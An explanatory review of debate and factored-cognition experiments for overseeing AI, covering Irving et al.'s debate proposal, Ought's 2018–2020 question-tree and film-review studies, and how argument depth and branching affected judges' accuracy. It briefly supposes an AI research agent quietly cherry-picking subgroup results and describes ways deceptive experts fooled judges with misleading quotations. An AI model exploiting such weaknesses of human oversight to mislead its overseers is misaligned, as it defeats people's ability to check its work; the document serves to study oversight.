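# How deep and how wide arguments went in debate and factored-cognition experiments

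## What depth, branching and rounds mean, and what recursive argument was meant to achieve

Debate and factored cognition are two methods for checking an answer that is too hard for a person to check directly. Both break the argument for the answer into smaller claims, then break those down further until a person can judge what remains. Researchers proposed them for supervising AI systems, and they belong to a field called scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines as the supervision of AI systems more intelligent than humans. In theory, the resulting tree of claims can be enormous. How much of it an experiment explored depends on how many levels the argument went down and how many claims it covered at each level. How often the debaters spoke is a separate measure.

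### Judging someone who knows more than the judge

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper depends on many small decisions with more than one plausible option. It also depends on the agent following rules missing from its instructions, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert who reads only the finished paper will struggle to tell whether the agent broke that rule.

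More time to investigate does not necessarily help. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Computers can check some mathematical proofs that are too long for people to verify. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees could not certify it as a whole. Hales looked for a way to check it by computer, and proof assistants such as Lean now do that kind of work. An argument in ordinary language has no such checker, so a person or a model still has to judge the smallest piece, however finely someone divides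 the argument.

### Debate: one path through the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks at increasing levels of difficulty. At the first level, a person can demonstrate the task. At the next, a person cannot do the task but can recognise when it is done well, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. At higher levels, a person can recognise a good answer only if somebody points out the flaws in the bad ones. The alleged flaws may have flaws of their own, and so on.

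Their proposal turns this regress into a zero-sum game between two AI debaters. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the three authors treat its truth in any given setting as an empirical question.

*AI Safety via Debate* uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before Alice mentioned the passport.

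The exchange leaves out the beaches, the February temperatures and the case for Hawaii. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses. The full reason for the right answer is the tree of all points and counterpoints, which is far too big to show in full, and the debate follows one path down it. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet a single game between strong players is evidence about which move is best. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), described the aim as a series of simpler and simpler disputes that ends in a claim "simple enough for direct judging".

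Because a debate follows only one path, a debater who offers several arguments loses if the opponent breaks any one of them. People don't normally score a discussion this way, and a judge may still believe the other arguments. The format also works poorly when the evidence adds up from many weak sources. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise such evidence, with a stated confidence in each point, and that the other attack any part of the summary. They think this works when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

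The claim at the bottom of the path may still be too hard for the judge to assess. Suppose the debate is about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters can narrow their dispute to one inference in one lemma, but that inference may still involve free functors and left adjoints. The judge could in principle check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. It was an open question in 2018 whether real people could do this well, and the 2018 paper anticipated that readers would feel uneasy about it.

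### What the PSPACE result states

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theoretical case for debate with the problem of counting the primes below 1,024. Alice states the total and the number below 512, which fixes the number in the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits that half, and Bob picks again. After ten splits, one number remains. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime and do some addition and subtraction along the way. Doubling the range would add one more split.

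The general theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computer runs. For any such problem, there is a fast judge and a debate, with the same kind of limit on its length, for which perfect play by both sides produces the right answer. A fast judge working alone can settle only the problems in P. With one expert who supplies an answer to check, the judge can settle those in NP. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is far larger than either.

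Perfect play is a very strong condition. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation, and it also assumes that the judge makes no errors. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE. In OpenAI's 2020 debates between humans, some debaters made long arguments for false conclusions in which neither side could locate the mistake.

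### Factored cognition: many workers, many pieces

Factored cognition starts from delegation rather than conflict. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, introduced it in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question but can hand smaller tasks to up to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of which also has fifteen minutes. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, these two levels of delegation bring the total to 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of work.

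In a May 2018 talk, Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller described how real people would answer a question recursively. A worker sees one question in an isolated workspace and can answer it, take notes or ask subquestions. A different person answers each subquestion, knowing only what it contains about the larger problem. Each workspace has a budget, which the worker divides among the subquestions and which controls how large the tree grows. Multiplication splits up well this way. Stuhlmüller was less sure about a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, because a normal reader reaches it with habits and concepts from many earlier exercises, and a worker with only fifteen minutes would lack them.

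Ought distinguished factored generation, where workers produce an answer, from factored evaluation, where they check an answer that an expert has already given. Debate resembles factored evaluation, but a debate judge usually reads the whole exchange, which covers only the part of the argument that the debaters chose to dispute. In the factored evaluation that Ought (2020) tested, separate participants judged every step of an argument, each without seeing the other steps. Without an opponent to pick out the weak point, workers may have to check the entire argument tree.

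Stuhlmüller expected the tree to become intractable after a few levels. In the long term, he proposed to avoid building the large tree by training a model to imitate the output of a small tree of workers, then using copies of that model as the workers in the next tree. This is Paul Christiano's amplification approach, and Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand it. They point out that debate is better at handling a choice among many options. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements settle the vacation question: Alice names the best place, and Bob wins only if he can name a better one. Delegated pairwise comparison of 64 destinations takes 63 comparisons across six levels. Debate loses this advantage if an adversary chooses the subquestions in amplification, so the two methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest.

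### Depth, branching, rounds and turns

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Depth | The number of times an argument narrows from a claim to one of the claims supporting it, counted from the original question |
| Branching | The number of supporting claims or subquestions directly under one claim or question |
| Leaf | A claim at the bottom of the tree, which someone judges as it stands |
| Turn | One statement by one participant |
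| Round | One exchange in which each debater has spoken |
| Recursion | Making one disputed subclaim the subject of the next stage of the debate |
| Budget | Any limit on characters, time, questions, rounds or money that ends an argument |

Rounds and depth are easy to confuse because they match in simple examples, such as the prime-counting debate, which has ten rounds and a depth of ten. But if two debaters spend three rounds repeating themselves about the same claim, the depth is zero. If Alice gives three reasons, Bob asks what she means by the second, she explains, and he disputes it, the argument has taken four turns, or two rounds, and gone down one level.

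The only experiment with results in the 2018 paper shows that a debate can have several turns without getting deeper. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, with a trained classifier as the judge. The debaters saw the whole image, committed to rival answers, and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, against 59.4% when the pixels were random. With four, it was 85.2% against 48.2%. The six-pixel debates had six turns, or three rounds, but no pixel became the subject of further argument, so the gain in accuracy did not come from recursion.

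Published papers use "round" inconsistently. Irving and colleagues call the exchange "Alaska", "Bali" a two-round debate, so a round there is a single statement, but elsewhere they use the word for an entire game. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models trained on feedback from other models, compares formats labelled A, AB and ABA and describes the longer ones as having additional rounds. By the definitions above, ABA is three turns, or a round and a half. "Debate" also has two meanings. In some work, several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes from debate before a judge. Here, the word means only debate before a judge.

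A debate can also reduce its depth by branching more, so a figure for depth means little without the figure for branching. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks that step against its inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits of the record. This argument has a depth of one and a branching of about a million. If Alice and Bob repeatedly halved the same computation instead, they would need a depth of about twenty with a branching of two.

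### A tree of 364 claims

Suppose every claim rests on three supporting claims and the argument runs five levels below the original claim. The levels hold 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 claims, or 364 in total. Checking the whole tree means judging the 243 leaves directly and deciding, for each of the 121 claims above them, whether its three supporting claims establish it. At fifteen minutes per check, this would take 91 hours.

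A single path goes down five steps to one leaf. The judge considers those five inferences and the leaf, which takes an hour and a half at the same rate. Alice must still state all three supports at each level for Bob to choose from, so the judge sees fifteen supporting claims. A sixth level would add 729 claims to the tree and one step to the path.

The saving depends on Bob knowing which branch to follow. Suppose each claim needs all three of its supports, and only one of the 243 leaves is false. If Bob can tell at each level which branch leads to the false leaf, he reaches it in five steps. If he can only guess, he has a one in 243 chance of reaching it, and the debate saves almost nothing over reading every leaf.

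Errors are easier to find by guessing in some arguments than in others. Li and colleagues consider a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching an error by picking one of them at random. With three such levels, he needs on the order of 64 debates, times a logarithmic factor, while the full tree has 970,299 leaves. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error overturns the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the judge only to give verdicts.

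An experiment in natural language tests this reasoning only as far as its arguments went, so readers first need to know how deep and how wide they were, which the number of rounds doesn't measure. Readers also need to know what ended the argument and whether the judge could check the last claim. In the 2018 design, the argument ends when a debater gives up, but most real studies stop at a budget, which may run out while the dispute is still several levels above anything simple. Finally, the judge's accuracy needs to be compared with chance, the judge's own guess, or consultancy, in which the judge hears a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

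## Ought's question trees of 2019 and the problem of their size

Ought built a web app, Mosaic, that let people split a question into subquestions and then split those again. By July 2018, Ought had tried it only informally, with one person doing the whole breakdown. Late that year, Ought started a harder test, giving each subquestion to someone who could not see the rest of the tree.

### Trees and relays in 2018

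Over two months, Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They generally had 90 seconds in each workspace. One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but splitting it up in Mosaic took at least one to two hours. Participants therefore solved only a few of the questions they attempted before the hour ran out. Ought linked to the five trees from its second session but gave no figures for their depth or branching.

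Ought thought that participants would learn to solve these questions reliably if they had more time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and became more interested in limiting how much text could enter or leave a workspace, for example to 400 characters. To save time, it added "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit, who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. An oracle's answer replaces a whole subtree with a single leaf, which makes the tree smaller but requires assuming that ordinary workers could have handled that subtree.

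Ben Goldhaber ran another experiment for Ought during the same months, called Relay, which didn't use a tree. A player spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of problems that need both mathematics and programming, and then left notes and code for the next player. Ought counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts, or about 47 hours of work, in which players solved four of the 40 puzzles they tried.

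A relay doesn't branch, and a long relay may not be deep, because the tenth player may still be working on the same question as the first. The argument gets deeper only when a player defines a smaller task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, and a later player does it. Relay players also had to spend part of their ten minutes catching up on everything earlier players had left, whereas workers in a tree need to understand only their own question. The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug stayed in its code to the end.

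The result is weak evidence against splitting up work. Ought acknowledged that some players could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, so it is hard to tell which failures came from the ten-minute shifts. Most players also had little practice at helping the next person, which matters more in a relay than making progress oneself.

### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. Participants now only had to say which of two proposed answers was better, rather than produce an answer themselves, such as a list of the nouns in a sentence.

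The size of the trees was one reason Ought moved to factored evaluation. After a few experiments, Ought concluded that producing an answer to any task complex enough to be interesting required an extremely large tree. Oracles could handle the easy subtrees, but someone still had to choose which difficult ones to expand. Ought considered letting an adversary choose, who would win by finding a case where the breakdown of the task failed. Such an experiment would already have been close to factored evaluation.

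Ought also saw no point in using a tree to reproduce what an expert or a trained model could already do. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Training was another reason for the switch, because a model that learns by copying people's work will copy it imperfectly, and the examples alone don't show which imperfections matter. A judge who compares two answers supplies that information. Stuhlmüller compared the switch to moving from imitation learning, where a model learns to copy demonstrations, to reinforcement learning, where it learns to earn a reward.

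The change still left a tree of questions, because a judge who can't tell which answer is better has to ask subquestions, each with two competing answers of its own.

### The rules of the game

The game began with a review from Pitchfork, an online music magazine, and the question of what the reviewer thought of the album. Two experts could read the whole review, and each gave the judge an answer. One expert was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. The experts could choose which passages to quote, but they could not lie about a quotation's wording or its position in the text.

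The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer. Each question started a new game, in which the two experts gave competing answers and a different judge had to work out which one was honest. That judge could also ask questions, which went to further judges under the same rules. A branch ended only when a judge chose between two answers without asking anything. The rules therefore limited branching to six but, as Ought described them, set no limit on depth.

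In a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller used a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk to show how such a game could reach something simple. The project was a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. One expert says the plan had fundamental problems. The other says it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it, and argues this on the grounds that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete.

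The judge asks how strong that argument is, and the experts disagree again. A new judge asks whether the programme's makers doubted that the method would work at full scale. Each expert produces a quotation. One is about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other says that they built a small boat but doubted that anybody could build an aircraft carrier this way. A judge who knows nothing about the project can see which quotation answers the question. The path has a depth of two and ends with a comparison of two short passages. Stuhlmüller used the example to explain the mechanism, so it isn't evidence that judges usually got this far.

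Ought rewarded the malicious expert for fooling the judge but only asked the honest expert to be accurate and helpful, so the contest was not the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues had proposed. Stuhlmüller said that honest experts should eventually receive a reward too. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, added that Ought gave malicious experts many advantages that honest ones lacked, because people might not find the best ways to cheat. A win for the malicious expert could therefore come from these advantages or from a weakness in the method.

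### A tree with 42 subquestions and no answer

One game ran for more than two months without answering the original question. Its judges asked 42 subquestions, and 22 participants worked on 195 assignments. Ought presented it as an extreme example. That is about four and a half assignments per question, including the original, but only about three assignments a day, so participants probably spent much of the two months waiting for others to take their turns. A judge who has asked a question has to wait for everything below it to finish.

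Ought did not report how deep this unfinished tree was, and the depth can't be worked out from the number of subquestions, 42. If every judge asked all six questions, the top judge would ask six and the six judges below would ask 36, making 42 subquestions at two levels. The matching total is no reason to think the real tree had this shape. With three questions per judge, there would be 39 subquestions at three levels. If every judge asked only one, 42 subquestions would make a single path 42 levels deep. Assuming that the six-question limit applied throughout, the depth was between two and 42 levels.

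The calculation is more useful for showing how quickly a game can become too large to manage. A third full level would add 216 subquestions, for a total of 258, and a fourth would bring the total to 1,554. A group could easily spend two months on a tree and still be only a few levels below the original question.

The game's limits of six questions and 650 characters kept each judge's task small, but every new judge received a fresh allowance. Ought's published 2019 rules had no equivalent of Mosaic's earlier time budgets, which workers divided among their subquestions.

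### Most Interesting Branch

No one can tell from an unfinished tree whether a way of asking questions leads to the right answer, so Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and malicious experts agreed to explore one path down the tree, and each yielded to the other's answers everywhere else. In a tree with three levels, new judges would have to settle three subquestions instead of as many as 258. Shah noted the similarity to debate, and OpenAI's experiments with human debaters in 2019 also followed a single path.

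Exploring only one branch leaves the rest of the tree unchecked. The honest expert has to recognise which branch contains the decisive mistake, and the malicious expert has to agree to explore it. Even then, one branch may not be enough. Suppose the judge asks what a reviewer thought of an album's singing, lyrics and production, and the malicious expert lies about all three. If the experts explore only the question about the singing, the honest expert can expose that lie but has to let the other two stand. The judge then has one true answer and two false ones, and may well choose wrongly about the album.

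In the debate design of Irving and colleagues, a debater loses if the opponent refutes any one of their arguments, so exposing the lie about the singing would be enough to win. Ought's short description of Most Interesting Branch includes no such rule. Without one, the game works best when the answer depends on a single disputed point, but an opinion about an album often depends on several.

Ought did not report how many games finished under either set of rules, or how often judges chose the honest answer. The judges' accuracy therefore cannot be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably for reading comprehension.

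### Strategies that did not emerge, and mistakes that did

By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments. Ought had hoped participants would discover good strategies by trying to win. They found some tactics, but many suited only the game's rules and Pitchfork reviews. Ought wanted strategies that would also work on other open-ended questions.

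Participants and staff wrote down several candidates:

- Split each answer into separate claims, and have the experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better.
- Have the experts state how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it may mislead, then provide the evidence that would help the judge most.
- Always ask the experts what procedure to use for comparing the answers, and then follow it.
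- Have the experts write out a complete hierarchical argument for each answer in a standard format before anyone starts checking.

Ought did not think any of these was sufficient alone. The last one handles size better because a judge can see how large an argument is before starting it. In the other three, the tree can keep growing as judges ask more questions.

Ought concluded that a few people needed to focus on developing strategies, preferably people with some background in probability and logic. Shah took the difficulty as a sign that human overseers would need training, but thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support any big conclusions.

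The malicious expert also sometimes won because a participant misread the text or the question. Even skilled people made such mistakes, and a larger tree gives them more chances to do so. If each of 43 judgments has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 11%. Not every mistake would change the final answer, but a wrong answer to an important subquestion can mislead the judge who relies on it.

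Ought's remedy was to give the same task to several people and let them vote. In the same example, three voters per judgment raise the chance of getting all 43 right to 73%, assuming that people make their mistakes independently. If a misleading quotation fools most of the voters, they will outvote anyone who isn't fooled. Voting also triples the number of judgments, which is a serious problem when the trees are already too large to finish.

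Years later, Ought gave another reason its human experiments had been hard to interpret. When one failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the method had failed or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. Their findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on the chosen task. The unfinished tree is ambiguous in the same way, since it may show that factored evaluation needs too much work, that album reviews are a poor place to start, or that the participants needed better strategies.

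In October 2019, Ought decided to have its own staff design the strategies and to test them in smaller steps, starting with single-layer trees. The report that followed in January 2020 was about claims from film reviews. Ought fixed the shape of each argument in advance and allowed at most two levels.

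## Ought's 2020 comparison of arguments with zero, one and two levels

For its next experiment, Ought kept the trees small by having an expert write the whole argument before anyone judged it. William Saunders had suggested a similar approach in 2019, which Ought described that year in *What we do and why* as "Factored Justification". He and five colleagues reported the new experiment in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. They prepared three versions of each argument, with zero, one and two levels of support, and compared how well people judged them.

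### Building an argument about a film review

The arguments were about reviews by the American film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a randomly selected review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." About half the claims were true. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that a claim was true or that it was false, and Ought treated the expert's opinion as the correct answer.

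The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review, even when the claim was false. Another expert who had read the review tried to undermine every step, for instance by showing that a quotation meant something else in context. These rebuttals could contain only quotations, without explanation.

Judges did not see the review at any depth. At depth zero, they saw only the claim. At depth one, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth two, different people judged different steps. One person saw a subclaim with its quotations and rebuttal, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Another saw the main claim, its subclaims and a rebuttal, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

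Ought counted the step from a claim to its quotations as a level. Judges at depth one therefore had evidence that judges at depth zero lacked, but they still had only one claim to consider. Only at depth two did one claim rest on others. If judges do better at depth one than at depth zero, that shows quotations help. Comparing depth one with depth two tests whether splitting up an argument helps.

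Ought built 51 trees and analyzed the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step. At depth two, these 49 trees had 207 steps, an average of 4.2 each. One step in each tree went from the subclaims to the main claim, and the other 158 each went from quotations to a subclaim, so a main claim had about 3.2 subclaims on average. No tree had more than five steps. Participants made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth zero, 344 at depth one and 1,552 at depth two.

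Every argument with any support reached quotations from the review, because Ought fixed the depth in advance. The 2019 games had no such guarantee.

### From estimates to a verdict

Judges gave each step a probability between 0% and 100%. Ought combined their estimates by taking a single percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. The step passed if the combined estimate was above a chosen threshold. A low percentile gives more influence to the most sceptical judges.

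Ought classified the main claim as true only if every step passed. This rule makes sense when every step of the argument is necessary. It resembles the rule in Irving and colleagues' debate design, except that Ought's judges had to assess every step.

### What the judges could tell

People who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when Ought made them choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. This means that judges at the other depths couldn't have done well just by knowing what film reviews usually say.

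Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that judges accept. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, including rejections of false claims. The published counts give these results:

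| | Depth zero | Depth one | Depth two |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 2/2 = 1.00 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Recall | 2/25 = 0.08 | 9/25 = 0.36 | 10/24 = 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 28/51 = 0.55 | 33/51 = 0.65 | 34/49 = 0.69 |

Accuracy at depth zero was 0.55, only slightly better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right about half the time. Judges at depths one and two also rejected most claims. They accepted only 11 at each depth, but nearly all of those were true.

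The improvement over depth zero is small but probably real. Ought was just as free to search for good settings at depth zero, yet it could accept only two true claims there, so searching alone probably doesn't explain the nine at depth one. Judges also found serious weaknesses more often in arguments for false claims. At least one step had a 25th-percentile estimate below 25% in nine of the 25 depth-two trees for false claims, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims.

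### Why depth two did not clearly beat depth one

Accuracy rose from 0.65 at depth one to 0.69 at depth two, but the counts include all 51 trees at depths zero and one and only 49 at depth two. Of the two extra claims, one was true and one was false. Without them, depth one would have between 31 and 33 correct verdicts out of 49, depending on how judges had classified those two, compared with 34 at depth two. Judges were therefore right about only one to three more film reviews at depth two. With about 50 trees, the standard error of either accuracy figure is almost seven percentage points.

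Ought also chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, separately for each depth. It had picked a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but the setup had changed too much for that threshold to be useful. The choice made a large difference. Ought gave precision, recall and accuracy for three other settings at depth two, and it is possible to work back from those to the number of trees:

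| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.55 |

The same judgments of the same trees give an accuracy anywhere from 0.55 to 0.69. This range is as wide as the difference between depth zero and depth two in the earlier table.

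The settings matter so much because judges disagreed widely about whether the same evidence supported the same claim. Judges were also too trusting, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the expert thought the claim was false. Nearly all of them agreed that some true claims were true, but they never agreed as strongly that a false claim was false. Averaging their estimates would therefore have let through more false claims, which helps explain why the best setting at depth two relied on the most sceptical judges.

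That setting is rather extreme. With seven or eight estimates for a step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest estimate. A depth-two tree had about 32 judgments on average, and any one of them could make the tree fail if it was much below 23%. The number of judges per step also varied, and under this setting a step with ten judges is more likely to fail than one with four. At depth one, the best setting was the 30th percentile with a threshold of 69%, which doesn't give a single judge that much power. The two accuracy figures therefore reflect different ways of combining estimates as well as different depths.

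Depth two had other advantages that have little to do with breaking down an argument. Judges who assessed a main claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while judges at depth one saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotations. The difference in useful text was smaller, because some of the extra characters were boilerplate. But each subclaim also came with its own quotations, so the tree could draw on more of the review. A depth-two tree also received about four and a half times as many judgments as a depth-one tree. Even if accuracy had clearly improved, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was the structure, the extra text or the extra judgments.

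The choice of claims should have favoured depth two as well. Ought's staff wrote them, knowing the aims of the experiment, and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-two tree would support best. The same expert wrote each claim and the argument for it. Ought did not check whether experts were worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones. If they were, judges may have rejected some false claims because of poor arguments that a more determined opponent would have improved.

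The experiment may have been too easy to show the benefit of a second level. Small trees can support only claims close to what the text says, and a few well-chosen quotations may be enough for those. Ought thought that depths one and two might be too similar and that a difference might appear only in deeper trees. It concluded that its results didn't establish whether the two depths differed significantly.

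### The cost of the weakest-step rule

Adding steps gives judges more chances to wrongly reject a sound argument. Suppose that judges accept each valid step 90% of the time and that their mistakes on different steps are independent. A one-step argument then passes 90% of the time, while an argument with 4.2 steps, the average at depth two, passes about 64% of the time (0.9^4.2 ≈ 0.64). For the longer argument to pass 90% of the time, judges would have to accept about 97.5% of valid steps.

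Treating mistakes as independent is a simplification. If a vaguely worded main claim confuses people throughout a tree, several mistakes fall on the same tree, and more of the other trees pass. But judges in the experiment accepted only 42% of true claims at the best setting. If mistakes were independent, with 4.2 steps per tree, judges would have accepted each step about 81% of the time. They were right to reject some steps, because experts also made mistakes when arguing for true claims.

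The rule also makes false claims easier to reject, though not always for a good reason. Suppose a false claim has a tree with one bad step, which judges catch 60% of the time, and 3.2 good steps, each of which they wrongly reject 10% of the time. They will reject the claim about 71% of the time. In 60% of cases they find the flaw, and in another 11% they miss it but reject a good step. Judges can therefore reject more false claims with a deeper tree without reasoning any better, so the deeper tree is only an improvement if they don't also reject too many true claims.

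### Where the verdicts went wrong

To study individual mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that judges had accepted and 12 true claims that they had rejected, though the rates it published for this setting imply eight accepted false claims rather than nine. Many of the trees for these claims had more than one problem.

Some false claims survived because the evidence against them didn't fit in a short quotation. One such claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, as other remarks in the review made clear, such as one that a member of the group had graduated from college. But those remarks were scattered through the text, and the opposing expert had only 200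 characters.

Ought described this pattern as one in which a reader who sees only the quotation would think the false claim more than 60% likely, but a reader of the whole review would think it less than 10% likely. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough to correct the impression, but in other cases the relevant context was spread across an entire review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing, which contributed to eight of the nine false positives. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had reached the world even though China had banned the film. Its four supporting subclaims covered the film's view of Chinese history, its criticism of Chinese communism, its controversial reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they sound convincing, but none of them links the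 reviewer's excitement to the film's politics. The reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history.

This mistake was in the inference from the subclaims to the main claim, so a judge who accepted every subclaim would still have had to notice the gap. The opposing expert could not point it out, because a review contains no statement about what is missing from an argument about it. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals as claims, each with its own quotations and rebuttal. In the other example, an expert could then have claimed that the activists were adults and supported this with several quotations. The change would make arguments more like debates and the trees larger.

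Ought also blamed overly complex steps for eight of the nine false positives. Even at the bottom of the tree, judges often had to weigh fine differences in wording or decide how a quotation affected a rebuttal. Ought suggested making the steps simpler, which would again require larger trees. For a later experiment, it considered an easier subject, such as arguments about arithmetic.

True claims raised a different problem when the evidence was indirect. In one film review, a long paragraph describes how the main character, Ruth, puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 false negatives, and Ought expected deeper trees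 to help.

Deeper trees might help if an expert can explain what each part of such a paragraph contributes. The weakest-step rule makes this harder, though, because it treats every subclaim as necessary. If five details each suggest that the reviewer liked the film, doubt about one of them should make a judge only slightly less confident, but under the rule it defeats the whole argument. To avoid this, the expert would have to combine the details into a single step, which might be too complex to judge easily.

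The people who wrote the arguments also made mistakes, which contributed to eight of the 12 false negatives. In three cases, a subclaim was more specific than it needed to be, which gives judges an extra reason to reject a true claim. Ought later decided that three of the nine false positives involved a claim that wasn't necessarily false, and that the truth was ambiguous for five of the 12 false negatives. If so, marking those eight judgments as errors may overstate how wrong the judges were.

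Judges were also less isolated than Ought intended. It had too few participants to give every step of a tree to a different person, so many of them saw several steps from the same tree. Ought excluded judgments that participants said this had affected, and nobody judged both the depth-one and the depth-two version of an argument. Some influence may have remained, which would make isolated judges seem to perform better than they do.

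### Plans for depth five

Ought hoped to show that accuracy improves with depth. It expected a depth-five tree to reliably settle a wider range of claims than a depth-two tree, and the method to eventually work for whole collections of books. In the long run, it wanted people with no knowledge of a subject to be able to spot-check an expert's complicated argument.

The figures from depth two give some idea of how difficult this would be. If every claim had three subclaims, with quotations only at the bottom, a depth-five tree would have 121 steps. At the 7.5 judgments per step that Ought collected at depth two, checking the whole tree would take about 900 judgments. If judges accepted 90% of valid steps and their mistakes were independent, they would approve a sound tree only about three times in a million. To approve it 90% of the time, they could reject only about one valid step in 1,150.

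Spot-checking would need far fewer judgments, but somebody would have to know which steps to check. Having more people vote on each step might not help much, because judges in the film-review experiment tended to believe false claims when a quotation seemed to support them.

Ought never published a test of deeper claim trees. When Owain Evans (2020), one of the experiment's researchers, posted *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* on LessWrong, a reader, Wei Dai, thought the experiments were not very conclusive. He asked whether this was the final update and what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. Ought's *Updates*, its list of announcements and reports, includes no later experiment of this kind. Ought turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, a research assistant, and resumed work on factored cognition with language models in place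 of human participants.

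## OpenAI's 2019 physics debates and the move to a fixed depth limit

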